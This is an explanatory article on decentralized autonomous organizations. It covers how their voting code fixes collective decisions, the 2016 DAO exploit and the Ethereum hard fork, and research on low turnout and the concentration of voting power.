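# What Decentralized Autonomous Organizations Show About Encoding Collective Values in Software

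## What is a DAO, and which group decisions does its code fix?

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that runs its decision rules and its money, at least in part, through programs on a blockchain. Members propose actions and vote on them. In the fullest form of a DAO, the programs then carry out the winning proposals without a treasurer or director. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Hassan and De Filippi, 2021) defines a DAO as a system that lets people govern themselves through self-executing rules on a public blockchain, independent of central control. The best-known DAOs govern financial software such as exchanges and lending markets. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) also lists DAOs that fund scientific research, own digital art in common or invest in start-ups.

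Cryptocurrency enthusiasts began writing about "decentralized autonomous corporations" around 2013. The first DAO to attract wide attention was a 2016 venture fund, confusingly named The DAO. (With a capital T, the term means only that fund.) By October 2026, the voting website Tally indexed 7,864 organizations. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) examined the index in *Systematizing DAO Governance* and found that fewer than half of the organizations had ever recorded a proposal.

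### Blockchains, contracts, tokens and treasuries

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. Each computer checks every new batch of transactions, or block, against the shared rules and rejects it if any part is invalid, so no single operator can quietly alter the record. Bitcoin, which dates from 2008, used this design for payments, and Ethereum extended it to programs. A blockchain's rules can change when its users install new software. The US standards agency, NIST (2018), describes a hard fork as an update that is not backwards compatible, so users must adopt it to keep dealing with those who have. If some refuse, the chain splits in two.

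A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain. It runs as written whenever someone calls it by sending a transaction that names one of its functions. If the call does not meet the program's conditions, it fails.

A governance token is a tradable unit that gives its holder votes in a DAO. Most DAOs use token-weighted voting, which counts votes in proportion to tokens rather than one per person. A whale is a holder or delegate with enough tokens to sway results alone or nearly alone.

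The treasury is the money the DAO owns, usually held as tokens. In the strictest arrangement, a smart contract holds the treasury and releases funds only after a successful vote. *What is a DAO?*, an introduction on ethereum.org, describes some groups that instead keep their funds in a shared wallet, which 5 to 20 trusted members control by joint signature. After a vote, those members make the payment. The code prevents any one of them from taking the money alone, but it does not force them to follow the vote.

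### From a forum post to a transaction

Uniswap, a program for trading tokens without a broker, has a DAO whose members vote with a token called UNI. Uniswap's *Governance Process*, last updated in April 2026, describes the steps a proposal goes through.

A Uniswap proposal starts as a post on a web forum, open for comment for at least seven days. If no rough agreement has emerged by then, the author should stop, although no program enforces this. The proposal then goes to a five-day off-chain vote on Snapshot, a website where members vote without paying blockchain transaction fees. An off-chain vote only signals what voters want. To pass this stage, the proposal needs 10 million UNI in favour and more votes for it than against.

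Someone then has to turn the proposal into code. The software firm OpenZeppelin publishes ready-made voting contracts called Governor. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance* explains that a proposal submitted to these contracts contains a list of actions, each with a target address, a function call and an amount of ether (Ethereum's currency), plus a description for human readers. To submit a coded proposal at Uniswap, a person needs 1 million UNI of voting power.

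The on-chain vote, whose result a smart contract carries out, opens after a two-day wait and lasts seven days. Contracts of this type weight votes by an earlier snapshot of token balances, so nobody can vote and then pass their tokens to a friend to be counted again. They count only tokens that the owner has assigned to a delegate, who can vote with them while the owner keeps ownership. Owners who want to vote themselves have to name themselves as delegates.

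A Uniswap proposal needs 40 million UNI in favour to pass. This is Uniswap's version of a quorum, the minimum voting power that must take part for a vote to count. A successful proposal then enters a timelock, a compulsory delay before execution, which lasts two days at Uniswap. After that, anyone can trigger the execution. The whole process takes at least 23 days.

### A worked vote

Suppose a DAO has issued 100 million tokens. The owners of 30 million have named a delegate, and the other 70 million carry no votes. The quorum is 4 million, or 4% of the supply, the percentage OpenZeppelin describes as usual. Someone proposes to pay a software team from the treasury.

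One holder with 3 million votes and 60 smaller voters with 10,000 each support the payment, for a total of 3.6 million. Another 1,200 people with 2,000 votes each oppose it, for a total of 2.4 million. A delegate with 600,000 votes abstains. OpenZeppelin's standard counting module counts both votes for and abstentions toward the quorum, and their total of 4.2 million is enough to meet it. Since the votes for also outnumber the votes against, the contract pays the team after the timelock.

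Other reasonable rules would have stopped the payment, on exactly the same ballots:

| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for and abstentions count towards the quorum; simple majority | 4.2 million towards a quorum of 4 million; 3.6 million for, 2.4 million against | Passes |
| Only votes for count towards the quorum | 3.6 million towards a quorum of 4 million | Fails |
| Two-thirds majority of votes for and against | 60% for | Fails |
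| One vote per person | 61 for, 1,200 against | Fails |

The delegate who abstained decided the outcome, because the proposal would have missed its quorum without that abstention.

### Six layers of authority

The technology doesn't make any one row of that table correct. Whoever sets up the contracts has to choose, and each choice is a judgment about how the group should run. Madhwal and colleagues sort these choices into six layers of authority, any of which can hold power over the outcome.

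Members can vote only on what someone proposes, so the first decision is who can submit a proposal. Uniswap requires 1 million UNI, while OpenZeppelin's sample code sets the threshold at zero. A high threshold filters out spam, as Madhwal and colleagues note, but it leaves the agenda to wealthy holders and established delegates. With a low threshold, everyone has more proposals to read. Forum moderators and community habits also affect which ideas advance, without any code.

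The voting and delegation layer determines who is a member and how much each member's vote counts. In a token-based DAO, anyone who buys a token becomes a member. *What is a DAO?* describes two alternatives. A share-based DAO requires newcomers to apply, usually with an offer of money or work, and lets departing members take their proportionate share of the treasury. A reputation-based DAO awards votes for past contributions, and nobody can buy or transfer them. These designs reflect different ideas of what entitles a person to a say: money at risk, the consent of existing members, or work done.

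Decision thresholds set how much agreement a proposal needs to pass. A low quorum lets more proposals through but makes the treasury easier to capture, while a high one can paralyse the group. In 11 of the 54 DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues studied, the quorum was larger than all the voting power that holders had delegated at the time, so no vote could succeed until holders delegated more.

Execution constraints govern what happens between a proposal's approval and its execution. OpenZeppelin recommends a timelock, which delays execution so that users who disagree with a decision can leave before it takes effect. Madhwal and colleagues point out that the delay helps those who stay only if someone notices the problem and someone has the power to stop it.

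This layer also covers upgrades, including changes to the rules themselves. The lending program Compound began with a voting contract that nobody could alter. According to Tally, a DAO using it had to deploy a new contract and transfer control of the timelock to it in order to change the quorum. Compound's later version lets an ordinary vote change such settings, which is far more convenient but also allows a majority under the current rules to set future ones.

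A DAO's code can also give certain people the authority to intervene. Many DAOs have a security council, a small group whose joint signatures can change or halt contracts in an emergency. OpenZeppelin offers an optional "guardian" who can cancel a proposal at any stage, and the founders of Nouns can veto successful votes, which the DAO otherwise executes automatically. These people can act in minutes, while a vote takes weeks. But they also hold power separate from the voters', so it matters exactly what they may do and whether the voters can remove them.

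The last layer is external dependencies. A smart contract cannot look up a market price, so it relies on an oracle, a service that feeds it outside data. Whoever picks the oracle helps determine which data the contract accepts. DAOs also depend on ordinary websites. Tally, one of the two main sites for Uniswap's on-chain votes, wound down in 2026, and another firm had to take over its voting app.

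### What members want, what the vote records, what the code does

A Uniswap decision of December 2025 shows how much these can differ. In *UNIfication Proposal*, Adams, Ng and Walsh (2025) proposed three measures on behalf of Uniswap Labs, the company that develops the software, and the Uniswap Foundation. The DAO would use part of the trading fees to "burn" UNI, which means destroying tokens to make the rest scarcer. It would also burn 100 million UNI from the treasury at once and give Labs a budget of 20 million UNI a year.

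Members raised more specific points on the forum. One wanted the fees to build up in the treasury as a fund of all the tokens traded on Uniswap. Another asked why the DAO should burn its own tokens before Labs had given up the fees it had collected on its website. A third worried that lower payments would drive away the people who supply the exchange with tokens to trade.

Voters could not express any of this on the ballot. According to The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025), they cast more than 125 million UNI in favour and 742 against. These totals measure support for the package over no package. They don't show how many of those voters liked the burn but only tolerated the budget, or would have preferred the treasury fund if anyone had offered it.

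The code carried out only part of the proposal. Adams, Ng and Walsh attached eight function calls to the on-chain vote. Five burned the 100 million tokens, redirected fees and approved two years of budget. The other three signed legal agreements, written in ordinary language, on the DAO's behalf. The proposal also included a promise that Labs would cut the fees on its own website and wallet to zero. None of the eight calls changes those fees, so that part depended on Labs doing it.

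An independent reviewer in the *UNIfication Proposal* forum thread simulated the calls before they ran and found that they would work as intended. The reviewer also noticed that executing them would sign the services agreement for the DAO, although Labs had not yet signed it. People need to make checks like this because the contract does not compare a proposal's description with its code. OpenZeppelin's version uses a digital fingerprint of the description only to help identify the proposal. If voters passed a proposal titled "Grant to the team" whose code made a transfer to its author's own account, the contract would pay the author.

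### "Code is law"

Balietti and colleagues trace the slogan "code is law" to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who was writing about the internet well before blockchains existed. With DAOs, it came to mean something stronger, that whatever the program does when someone calls it is the group's decision and nobody has the standing to undo it.

Supporters hoped this would make organizations predictable and remove the need to trust officials. Members could read the rules before putting money in and know that the same rules would apply to everyone, whatever anyone later wished. *What is a DAO?* promises an organization with no "CEO who can spend funds on a whim", in which strangers need to trust only the code. Early enthusiasts went further. Hassan and De Filippi quote a 2013 description of "incorruptible" corporations that would run "without any human involvement".

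Both hopes are partly justified, but only for the part of a DAO that runs on-chain. A group that votes on Snapshot and pays from a shared wallet still has to trust the wallet's signers, and a group with a guardian or a security council has to trust that person or body. The code is predictable in that a reader can work out what it will do in a given case, but the result may be unwanted if its programmers never considered that case. Hassan and De Filippi observe that the rules execute independently of the will of the parties, and they leave open how far other forms of governance may overrule the code. That question had already come up in 2016, when an attacker used a bug to take about $50 million from The DAO and the Ethereum community changed the blockchain itself to get the money back.

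## What did the failure of The DAO in 2016 show about code and intention?

The German start-up Slock.it designed The DAO as an investment fund without a manager. From 30 April 2016, anyone could exchange ether for its voting tokens. When the sale closed four weeks later, it was the largest crowdfunding project up to that time. The community's DAO Wiki recorded a balance of 11.7 million ether, worth more than $150 million and about 14% of all ether in existence. More than 11,000 people had invested by 21 May, and later counts of holders exceeded 18,000.

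Contractors would propose projects, and volunteer curators would check the contractors' identities before a vote. According to Reason, the contract would automatically pay for a project if it won a majority and at least 20% of token-holders took part. A member could also leave by "splitting" from the fund, and the contract would then move that member's share of the ether into a new fund, or child DAO, that ran the same code.

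Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights* quotes the terms on the fund's website, which said that all plain-language descriptions were for "educational purposes" and that "The DAO's code controls" if a description conflicted with the program. The site told anyone who did not understand or accept the code not to buy tokens, and warned that bugs could cost investors all their ether. Yet a file that Slock.it published alongside the code said that "contract" was only a programmers' term and did not mean the code was a legally binding agreement. Investors were therefore supposed to treat the code as their whole agreement, even though it might not have been legally binding.

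### How one withdrawal became many

The attacker used the split function. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traced the theft through the code and found that the function ran its steps in the wrong order.

Suppose the fund holds 1,000 ether and has issued 1,000 tokens, of which one member owns 10. When that member splits, the function works out the share as 10 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000, or 10 ether. It then takes three steps:

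1. It moves the 10 ether to the child DAO.
2. It sends any investment profits due to the member to the member's address.
3. It sets the member's token balance to zero.

The problem is in the second step. An Ethereum address can belong to a program that can run its own code when a payment arrives. The attacker's program responded to the payment by calling the split function again. The first call had not yet reached its third step, so the contract still had 10 tokens on record and moved another 10 ether.

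| Call | Tokens on record | Ether moved | Total moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second, made during the first | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Third, made during the second | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Thirtieth | 10 | 10 | 300 |

The DAO had not yet earned any profits, so the payment was next to nothing, but even an empty payment would have let the attacker's program run. The amount per call also did not shrink as the fund emptied, because the function used totals from the time of the split proposal.

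Technical limits stopped the chain after about 30 calls. To get around them, the attacker moved the tokens to a second account just before the calls finished, so that the contract set an already empty balance to zero. The attacker could then start again with the same tokens. If the function had cancelled the tokens before paying anyone, the attacker's share would have been zero on the second call.

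Programmers already knew about this kind of bug. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), published the day of the hack on a blog that had called for a moratorium on the fund, pointed to an earlier security audit and a recent blog post that both described it. According to WithSecure Labs (2016), Slock.it's Stephan Tual wrote on 12 June that The DAO was not at risk. The developers had corrected the profit-paying function in a planned update, but Daian found that the update would not have prevented the theft, because the split function was still unsafe in combination with the corrected one. Reviewers tend to check functions one at a time, which may be why so many of them missed the flaw.

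### Why there was time to respond

On 17 June, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth $50 million and nearly a third of the fund. But the ether went into a child DAO, and nobody could withdraw from a new child DAO until its creation period ended. The same day, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) that the attacker could not withdraw any ether for about 27 days. The delay was part of the same code as the bug, and the attacker could not bypass it.

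A group of friendly hackers then used the same bug to move the rest of The DAO's ether into a child DAO of their own before anyone else could take it. This secured about 70% of the ether. The argument over what to do next was mostly about the other 30%.

One option was to leave the blockchain unchanged. Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Emin Gün Sirer, Cornell computer scientists writing on Hacking Distributed (2016), estimated that investors would then lose between 30% and 100% of their money.

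In his first announcement, Buterin proposed a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that older software can still follow. Miners produced Ethereum's blocks at the time, supplying computing power in return for new ether and fees. Under the soft fork, they would have rejected any transaction that took money out of The DAO or its child DAOs. This would have frozen the stolen ether without reversing any transactions.

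Miners voted on the soft fork through the "gas limit", the amount of computation allowed in a block. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, explained that supporters should lower it, and that the freeze would take effect if the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000. Miners who did not update their software counted as voting no. The freeze would also have applied to members who had split from The DAO honestly, and the developers promised a later update to release them.

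Support was strong, but two days before the deadline Hess, Keefer and Sirer disclosed a serious flaw in the plan. Ethereum charges a fee, paid in "gas", for every step of computation, which makes it expensive to flood the network with work. A miner enforcing the freeze would have to run each transaction to discover whether it touched the stolen funds and, if it did, discard it and collect no fee. An attacker could therefore send endless heavy computations that each ended with a call to the frozen fund, and pay nothing. Miners could not reliably screen these out in advance, because a program can hide which address it will call until it runs. Lange (2016) confirmed the problem in *Security Alert*, on Ethereum's official blog, and suggested voting against the soft fork until someone found a better solution.

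Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued that the flaw affects any attempt by miners to exclude transactions based on what those transactions do, not only this patch. According to IBTimes UK's *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin*, Buterin considered this a blessing in disguise because it meant that a cabal of miners could not change Ethereum on its own. The flaw also ruled out the mildest form of intervention, leaving a choice between a hard fork and no intervention.

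### The vote and the hard fork

The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind much of Ethereum's development, did not want to make that choice. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that "no decision is the right one" and announced that a vote among ether holders would decide the default setting in Geth, a widely used program for running Ethereum. Users could still override the default.

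The vote ran for about a day on a website called carbonvote, which counted each holder's ether for or against. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) reports that more than 85% agreed to fork, and the exact figure was 87%. But holders of only 4.5 million of the 82 million ether in existence voted, a turnout of 5.5%. One address supplied about a quarter of the votes in favour, though the result would still have been 84% in favour without it. The low turnout is a larger problem, because nobody knows what the holders of the other 94.5% wanted.

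On 20 July, at block 1,920,000, the new software moved about 12 million ether from The DAO and its child DAOs into a refund contract. Holders could exchange every 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether, the price most of them had paid. The fork left all past transactions on record, including the theft, and changed the balances from that block onward, although Fortune (2016) called it "a full rollback". *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) called the change an "irregular state change". Under the old rules, no transaction could have moved that ether unless the code of the contracts holding it allowed the transfer.

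Even the refund needed human judgment. The formula did not fit everyone, partly because some buyers had paid more than the base price and partly because the attack had complicated the accounts. Wilcke's specification therefore gave the leftover ether to The DAO's curator, to distribute "as appropriate". The curator controlled about 463,000 ether on the day of the fork.

About 85% of miners moved to the new chain, but this may not be much better evidence of consent than the carbonvote, because miners also had to guess what other miners would do. Ethpool, a group that combined its members' computing power, held a poll in which 65% of the votes went against supporting the fork. It supported the fork anyway, because all the other major pools did and it did not want to risk its members' income on a chain that might be abandoned. The poll result was also doubtful, since one miner said a customer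 had rented mining machines at about 50% above the usual return, apparently to influence it.

*The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the fork as an emergency intervention by a fairly small group of influential people, which miners, exchanges, developers and users then ratified by adopting it. This account fits the sequence of events. The DAO's own voting procedure, which Slock.it had built for collective decisions, played no part in the rescue.

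### Ethereum Classic and the case for the code

Some miners and users refused the change and kept the old chain running under the name Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the fork now had coins on both chains, and the attacker kept the stolen money on the old one. Supporters of Ethereum Classic issued a declaration of independence, in which they promised to continue the original blockchain "free from censorship, fraud or third party interference".

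Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, the project's account of its own origins, argues that the attacker broke no rule of Ethereum or of The DAO, and that investors had accepted the risk of bugs when they bought their tokens. An open letter in the attacker's name, quoted by Fortune (2016), made the same argument. It described finding a "feature" that rewarded splitting with extra ether, said the attacker had "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether, and thanked The DAO. Bitcoin Magazine's legal analysis also acknowledged that the attacker might have complied with all of The DAO's terms.

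Someone could think the attacker behaved badly and still oppose the fork, because it affected everyone who used Ethereum. The project had advertised "unstoppable applications", programs that would keep working even if somebody bribed or threatened their makers. People could safely build on that promise only if it held when influential people wanted to break it. If a large enough loss can lead to balances being changed, users have to judge the platform's politics as well as read its code.

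Ethereum Classic adds that the people involved were not neutral. All 11 DAO curators had worked for the Ethereum project or its foundation, and many of those debating the fork owned DAO tokens. The investors got their money back, while everyone who held ether bore the risk of a split, so opponents compared the fork to the bank bailouts of 2008. Other contracts had lost money to the same kind of bug, but the fork did nothing for their users.

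Ethereum Classic's last argument is that the fork was unnecessary, because the friendly hackers had secured 70% of the ether and could have followed the attacker from one child DAO to the next, splitting each time, so that neither side could withdraw the rest. The hackers had indeed secured that 70%, and they later set up a refund contract on the old chain as well, but the stalemate over the rest is a prediction. It would have kept that money from the attacker without returning it to the investors, and nobody could say how long it would last.

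Keeping the old rules also left Ethereum Classic with fewer miners, which made it cheaper to attack. In 2019 and 2020, attackers who controlled most of its mining power spent the same coins twice, taking several million dollars in all. The chain was still running in November 2026.

### The case for the shared intention

Supporters of the fork could reply that nobody had ever agreed to let one member withdraw the same share hundreds of times. They could cite The DAO Wiki, which described each token as a portion of the fund's assets, and the split function itself, which calculated a proportional share and then cancelled the tokens. The programmers had written down what they meant but put two of the steps in the wrong order. On this view, the repeated withdrawals resulted from a programming mistake, not a decision by the group.

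The legal scholar Usha Rodrigues makes a more general argument in *Law and the Blockchain* (2019). She starts from the standard view that all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every event and it would cost too much to try. When something unexpected happens under an ordinary contract, a court works out what rule should apply. A smart contract has just as many gaps, but the program continues without any point at which a court can step in to fill them.

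Rodrigues allows that the law still has some power. It can reach identifiable people who promote a blockchain venture, and in 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that DAO tokens were securities, despite the disclaimers on the website. But that finding could not correct a balance on the blockchain. Only the people running Ethereum's software could do that, by agreeing to run different software.

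The argument for treating the community as the final authority is that a blockchain's rules have force only because people run software that applies them, and no one can oblige them to keep running the same version. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* credits the episode with establishing what Buterin calls the "social layer", the participants who together define and uphold the network's priorities. The survival of Ethereum Classic also supports this argument, since the majority did not force dissenters to accept its decision, although the dissenters lost most of the developers. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) announced that the foundation would concentrate its resources on the new chain and cited the carbonvote as one of the reasons.

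### What each view implies for incomplete rules

If the code is always right, a program has a rule for every case. But the rule for a case nobody thought of is an accident, and it favours whoever finds it first. The sensible response is to test more and put less money at risk. On the day of the attack, Buterin advised against putting more than about $10 million into most contracts until programmers had better tools and more experience.

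The literal view also permits more than its supporters want. The friendly hackers used the same bug as the attacker, so on this view their claim to the other 70% was equally good. And nothing in Ethereum's code prevented people from installing software that moved the money back. To condemn the hard fork, Ethereum Classic's supporters need a further principle, that people should not change a platform to reverse the result of a contract. There are good arguments for that principle, but no program enforces it. It depends on a shared understanding of what Ethereum was for, and the literal view was supposed to make such understandings unnecessary.

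Appealing to intention has a different weakness, because it is usually harder than it was with The DAO. Almost everyone agreed on what a split should pay. The stolen ether had not moved, the blockchain showed how many tokens each person held, and a simple formula could repay most holders. If the attacker had been able to sell the ether on the first day, taking it back would have hurt innocent buyers. If members had disagreed about what leavers deserved, there would have been no common intention to restore. Appealing to intention is harder still when someone buys enough tokens to win a vote and pays themselves from the treasury, because members did intend the winner of a vote to get the money.

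Someone also has to decide that the code is mistaken. In 2016 the community had no agreed procedure for this and had to invent two within a month, one that counted computing power and one that counted ether. Rodrigues observes that later DAOs began to write such procedures into their own structures, so that members would know beforehand who could fill a gap. The asset freezes of 2026 reopened the question of who should hold that power. If the community should hold it, it needs a way to find out what its members want, but the yes votes in the carbonvote represented less than 5% of all ether.

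## Who votes in DAOs, and whose preferences do the results record?

The carbonvote was an improvised poll on a single question. DAOs vote regularly and under published rules, but their turnout is often just as low. Reported turnout ranges from about 3% to more than 70%, largely because researchers and DAOs divide by different totals.

### Turnout as a share of what?

Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, has one of the most active DAOs. Its members vote with a token called ARB. According to a proposal on Tally, holders had delegated 348.61 million ARB, and an ordinary vote needed a quorum of 145.56 million. That quorum is 3% of all "votable" tokens, according to a separate proposal on Goverland, an app for following DAO votes. Under the DAO's rules, also on Goverland, all ARB is votable except tokens that the Arbitrum Foundation holds or that nobody claimed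 in the original giveaway. This leaves about 4.85 billion votable tokens. *Arbitrum DAO*, an article on the blockchain data site Dune, put the number of delegates at around 240,000 in March 2025.

Suppose that 6,000 of those delegates cast exactly 145.56 million votes:

| Turnout as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Votable tokens | 145.56 million ÷ 4.85 billion | 3% |
| Delegated tokens | 145.56 million ÷ 348.61 million | 42% |
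| Delegates | 6,000 ÷ 240,000 | 2.5% |

All of these rates are correct, but they measure different things. The share of votable tokens measures how much of the DAO's ownership took part, and the share of delegated tokens measures how active the delegates with voting power are. The share of delegates is harder to interpret, because one person can use many addresses and most "delegates" may represent only themselves. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) found that holders had named themselves in about 92% of the Uniswap delegations it traced.

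Most published figures for DAO turnout make sense once it is clear whether they are a share of all tokens or only of delegated tokens. Madhwal and colleagues averaged turnout over each DAO's recent votes and found a median of 4.3% of all tokens. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) gives about 5% of circulating tokens as typical. The forum post *DVP-Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* reports that Arbitrum's turnout rose from 40–55% to 55–65% of delegated tokens within a year. A later post, *DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO: Implementation & Parameters*, reports that it exceeded 70% at times in 2025, while the next most active DAO reached about 30%.

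The share of people who vote, counted by address, is also low. Madhwal and colleagues found that about 3.2% of delegates voted on a typical recent proposal. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (Meneguzzo, Schifanella and colleagues, 2025) used a broader measure, counting any address that had ever voted or made a proposal, and still found a median of 4.16% of members across 50 DAOs. *QOC DAO* (2025) cites a rate of 20–30% of token holders, but only for critical votes, which may attract more people.

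The denominator also affects what a DAO can decide. Arbitrum sets its quorum as a share of votable tokens, so the quorum rises with the token supply even if no more people vote. The quorum for changing the DAO's constitution had reached about 62% of delegated tokens, roughly double the next highest level in a comparison of large DAOs. The proposal on Tally recommended basing the quorum on delegated tokens instead, at 40% for ordinary votes and 50% for constitutional ones. That would keep the quorum achievable, but it would also lower the number of votes needed whenever holders withdrew their delegations.

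### How few delegates hold the votes

Madhwal and colleagues measured concentration in 54 DAOs on 5 October 2026. They started with every DAO that Tally indexed and kept those whose tokens they could match to market prices. The sample leaves out DAOs that vote only on Snapshot, and only 25 of the 54 had completed a vote in the previous year.

In the 52 DAOs with data on delegates, the largest delegate held a median of 41.6% of the delegated votes. The five largest held a median of 88.7%, and the ten largest 97.8%. Madhwal and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, by squaring each delegate's share of the votes and adding up the squares. The index is 1 when one delegate has all the votes and 0.25 when four delegates have equal shares. The median was 0.252, so a typical DAO was about as concentrated as one with four equal delegates.

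Another measure, the Nakamoto coefficient, is the smallest number of delegates who together hold more than half of the votes. Its median was 2. Madhwal and colleagues also counted how many of the largest delegates were needed to meet each DAO's quorum. One delegate was enough in 24 of the 38 DAOs where they could work this out (63%), and in 14 of 23 recently active DAOs (61%).

Madhwal and colleagues warn that this does not prove capture. A delegate who can meet the quorum alone may not vote, or may vote and lose to a majority on the other side. The figures also do not show that large delegates work together. They could, however, understate concentration, because they count addresses rather than owners. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) gives the example of someone who owns 51% of the tokens but spreads them over many addresses, making the DAO look decentralized.

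Low turnout also makes a large share of votes more powerful. A delegate with 41.6% of the delegated votes has a majority whenever less than 83% of those votes are cast, and even Arbitrum's turnout is lower than that.

Messias and Ide measured concentration in five DAOs up to June 2025 using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 if one holder has everything. The coefficient for token ownership was above 0.99 at Uniswap, Compound, the lending program Aave and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which registers readable names for addresses. It was 0.75 at Nouns, which has far fewer tokens. The coefficient for delegated voting power was above 0.94 in all five DAOs.

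Voting power had an extreme Gini coefficient of about 0.99 at both ENS and Uniswap, yet one delegate controlled half of the voting power at ENS, while 16 delegates together held half at Uniswap. Thousands of nearly empty addresses can push the coefficient close to 1 however power is divided among the largest holders. The number of delegates needed for a majority is more useful for predicting who can decide a vote.

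### How registration, staking and delegation concentrate power

Some of this inequality comes from who bought or received the tokens, but *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that DAOs' voting procedures add to it. The study examined the contracts of 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, using blockchain data from September 2025.

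Registration requires holders to activate their tokens before voting, as Uniswap's holders do when they name a delegate. It can exclude tokens that should not be used to vote, such as those in the DAO's own treasury or those promised to staff who have not yet earned them. Of the 48 DAOs, 36 required registration, and in those 36, on average, only 21% of the tokens members held were registered.

Many of the missing votes belong to tokens on exchanges or in lending programs. An exchange usually keeps its customers' tokens in its own wallets, and lending contracts often have no function for registering to vote. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending programs held more tokens than members had registered. Letting exchanges vote would raise turnout, but they would be voting with their customers' tokens. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered tokens at Uniswap in 2022, members objected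 so strongly that it withdrew and called the registration a mistake. Pahari and colleagues suggest that exchanges should instead pass the votes on to their customers, as some stockbrokers do with shares.

Staking means locking tokens in a contract for a time to vote with them. It discourages people from buying tokens just before a vote and selling them straight afterwards. At Curve, an exchange program, members must lock their tokens for four years to get the most votes and the largest share of the profits, a rule meant to give power to patient members. Many would rather not wait, so they give their tokens to an intermediary called Convex, which locks them and gives the members substitutes they can sell at any time. The members receive most of the profits, but Convex gets the votes. It held 53% of the voting power at Curve, and similar intermediaries held 57% at Angle and 65% at Balancer.

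Delegation had a smaller effect in most of the DAOs. Pahari and colleagues compared the combined share of the ten largest delegates with that of the ten largest direct voters. The delegates' share was more than 5 percentage points higher in about a fifth of the DAOs, and 19.5 points higher at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. In about 40% of the DAOs that allowed delegation, the difference was negligible. Most contracts let a holder name only one delegate, which is one cause of concentration. The exchange program 0x lets holders divide their votes among several delegates, and it was the only DAO where delegation reduced concentration.

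The evidence for staking is the strongest, because it shows specific intermediaries holding votes in specific DAOs. The case against registration is weaker, because many people who never registered may have been indifferent and might not have voted anyway.

### Why near-unanimous results can mislead

The people who do vote rarely seem to disagree. In *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026) investigated why, using 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot from October 2020 to November 2023. They compared the options on each ballot by list position, whether choosing them meant approving the proposal, and whether the proposal's author had voted for them.

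The vote of the proposal's author mattered most. An option the author chose received 58.8 percentage points more of the voting power than an otherwise similar option. The difference was 27.1 points for an option that approved the proposal, and 7.7 points for an option listed first instead of second.

Part of the author's advantage comes from the author's own tokens. In proposals where both the author and other people voted, removing the author's tokens reduced the advantage from 45.6 points to 29.7. The rest came from other voters, who may have been following the author, since Snapshot normally shows each vote and the running total while voting is open. In ballots with at least ten voters, authors cast the first vote 54% of the time, so they often had no existing majority to join.

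But this does not show that authors changed anyone's mind. Authors often drop a proposal that does badly in forum discussion, so those that reach a ballot may already have wide support. Balietti and colleagues use "bias" to mean an association, not a proven effect. They found a smaller author advantage, of 27 to 33 points, in the largest financial DAOs, where voters have more reason to study a proposal for themselves.

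A 95% vote in favour could therefore mean that members agreed beforehand, that they trusted the proposal's author, or that the author owned most of the tokens that voted. Balietti and colleagues recommend reporting the author's votes separately, shuffling the order of options and, where voters may be copying each other, hiding the running total until the vote closes. These changes would take little effort and would make it easier to tell which explanation is right.

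### Why most holders don't vote

Voting carefully takes time. A proposal may require a member to read code, judge a budget or predict how traders will respond to a new fee. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how much the member would gain from the right decision and how likely their vote is to change the outcome.

Suppose the right decision would raise a token's price by 1%. Someone with $1,000 of tokens would gain $10. If their vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the result, studying the proposal is worth a tenth of a cent to them. Someone with $10 million of tokens would gain $100,000 and might have a 1 in 10 chance of changing the result, which makes the same study worth $10,000. A small holder who cares about the outcome therefore still has good reason to spend the time on something else.

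The group still loses. If 10,000 people each hold $1,000, the right decision is worth $100,000 to them together, but none of them has a financial reason to work out which decision is right. Each would get the gain anyway if somebody else did the work.

Abstaining can even be considerate. Balietti and colleagues refer to the "swing voter's curse", the 1996 argument by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that uninformed people may do better to abstain and leave the decision to people who know more. Copying the vote of the proposal's author can make sense for a similar reason, since the author has probably studied the matter.

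Meneguzzo and colleagues found that participation tends to be higher in smaller DAOs. This fits the theory, because each vote is more likely to change the result when fewer are cast. But small DAOs may also consist mainly of founders and friends, who would take part anyway.

If abstaining is reasonable, it does not show consent. A holder who did not vote may have been content, indifferent or too busy, or may have left their tokens on an exchange. The result records the preferences of holders who found voting worth the trouble, and large holders are overrepresented among them.

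### Does delegation solve the problem?

Delegation lets thousands of holders rely on one person's research. Holders can also change delegates at any time, which should keep delegates responsive. Arbitrum's high turnout among delegated tokens suggests that delegation can at least produce regular voting.

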